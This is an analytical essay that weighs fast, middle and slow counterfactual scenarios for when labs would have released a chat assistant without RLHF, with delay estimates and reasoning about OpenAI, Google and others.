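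Nobody outside OpenAI's circle collected instruction-tuning data for a general assistant before ChatGPT. LaMDA's data was too narrow, and Dolly's came after ChatGPT. How long labs would have taken to build a chat-ready model without RLHF therefore depends mainly on how soon someone would have thought the data worth collecting.

**The decision to release** was less of an obstacle than Google's caution suggests. Releasing a model meant taking some risk, but Meta and Character.AI were both willing to, and OpenAI's leaders saw ChatGPT as a small trial.

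### Three scenarios

| Scenario | Delay after November 2022 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0–3 months | OpenAI's instruction-tuning work goes ahead without RLHF |
| Middle | 4–9 months | OpenAI starts collecting open-ended data only when GPT-3.5 is ready |
| Slow | 12–24 months | Supervised chatbots are too unreliable for large companies to release as assistants |

In the fast scenario, OpenAI's alignment team still exists and wants models to do what users intend, but it uses demonstrations and corrections throughout. From January 2021, it has supervised models on the API and receives customers' requests. By 2022 it has something like text-davinci-002, perhaps slightly weaker because no RLHF model helped to write its training data. Schulman's team then adds conversations and has people edit the model's replies over several rounds. The extra editing might add up to three months,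 or there might be no delay, because the company would save the time it actually spent on reward models and reinforcement learning.

In the middle scenario, OpenAI's researchers have GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and want a conversational assistant, but they have no contractors, demonstrations or earlier instruction models. The real chat project had all of these and took about ten or eleven months. Recruiting people and collecting a first dataset might add two or three months. If the model then needed one to three more rounds of corrections, at about two months each, the total delay would be four to nine months. The release would come between the end of March and the end of August 2023, by which time OpenAI would also have GPT-4. Google might have released a chat model first, if Pichai's recollection is right.

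The slow scenario assumes Habryka was right about bad outputs. Labs build supervised assistants on schedule, but testers keep provoking insults and dangerous advice, and adding examples doesn't fix the problem quickly enough. Large companies delay release until someone develops a form of preference training. That probably wouldn't take many years. Google, for example, would only have had to train LaMDA on the scores its classifiers already produced. Google showed LaMDA in May 2021 and opened Bard 22 months later, which gives a rough idea of how long a cautious company might wait.

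The middle scenario seems the most likely. The fast one assumes that OpenAI would have collected as many demonstrations, just as early, without planning to use RLHF. The slow one is the least likely, because it requires every capable lab to be as cautious as Google was. Microsoft was less cautious and kept Sydney running despite its faults, although by then it was competing with ChatGPT.

These ranges depend on guesses about how long each round of work would have taken, and two of the three scenarios concern OpenAI. If OpenAI had lost interest in chat after GPT-4 finished training, as some of its staff briefly did, the date would have depended on Google or a startup, and the delay could have been almost a year.

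In the fast scenario, the main loss would have been in quality, since people would usually have preferred the answers of an RLHF model built on the same base. But most of the public had never used a capable chatbot before November 2022, so many might have been impressed anyway.
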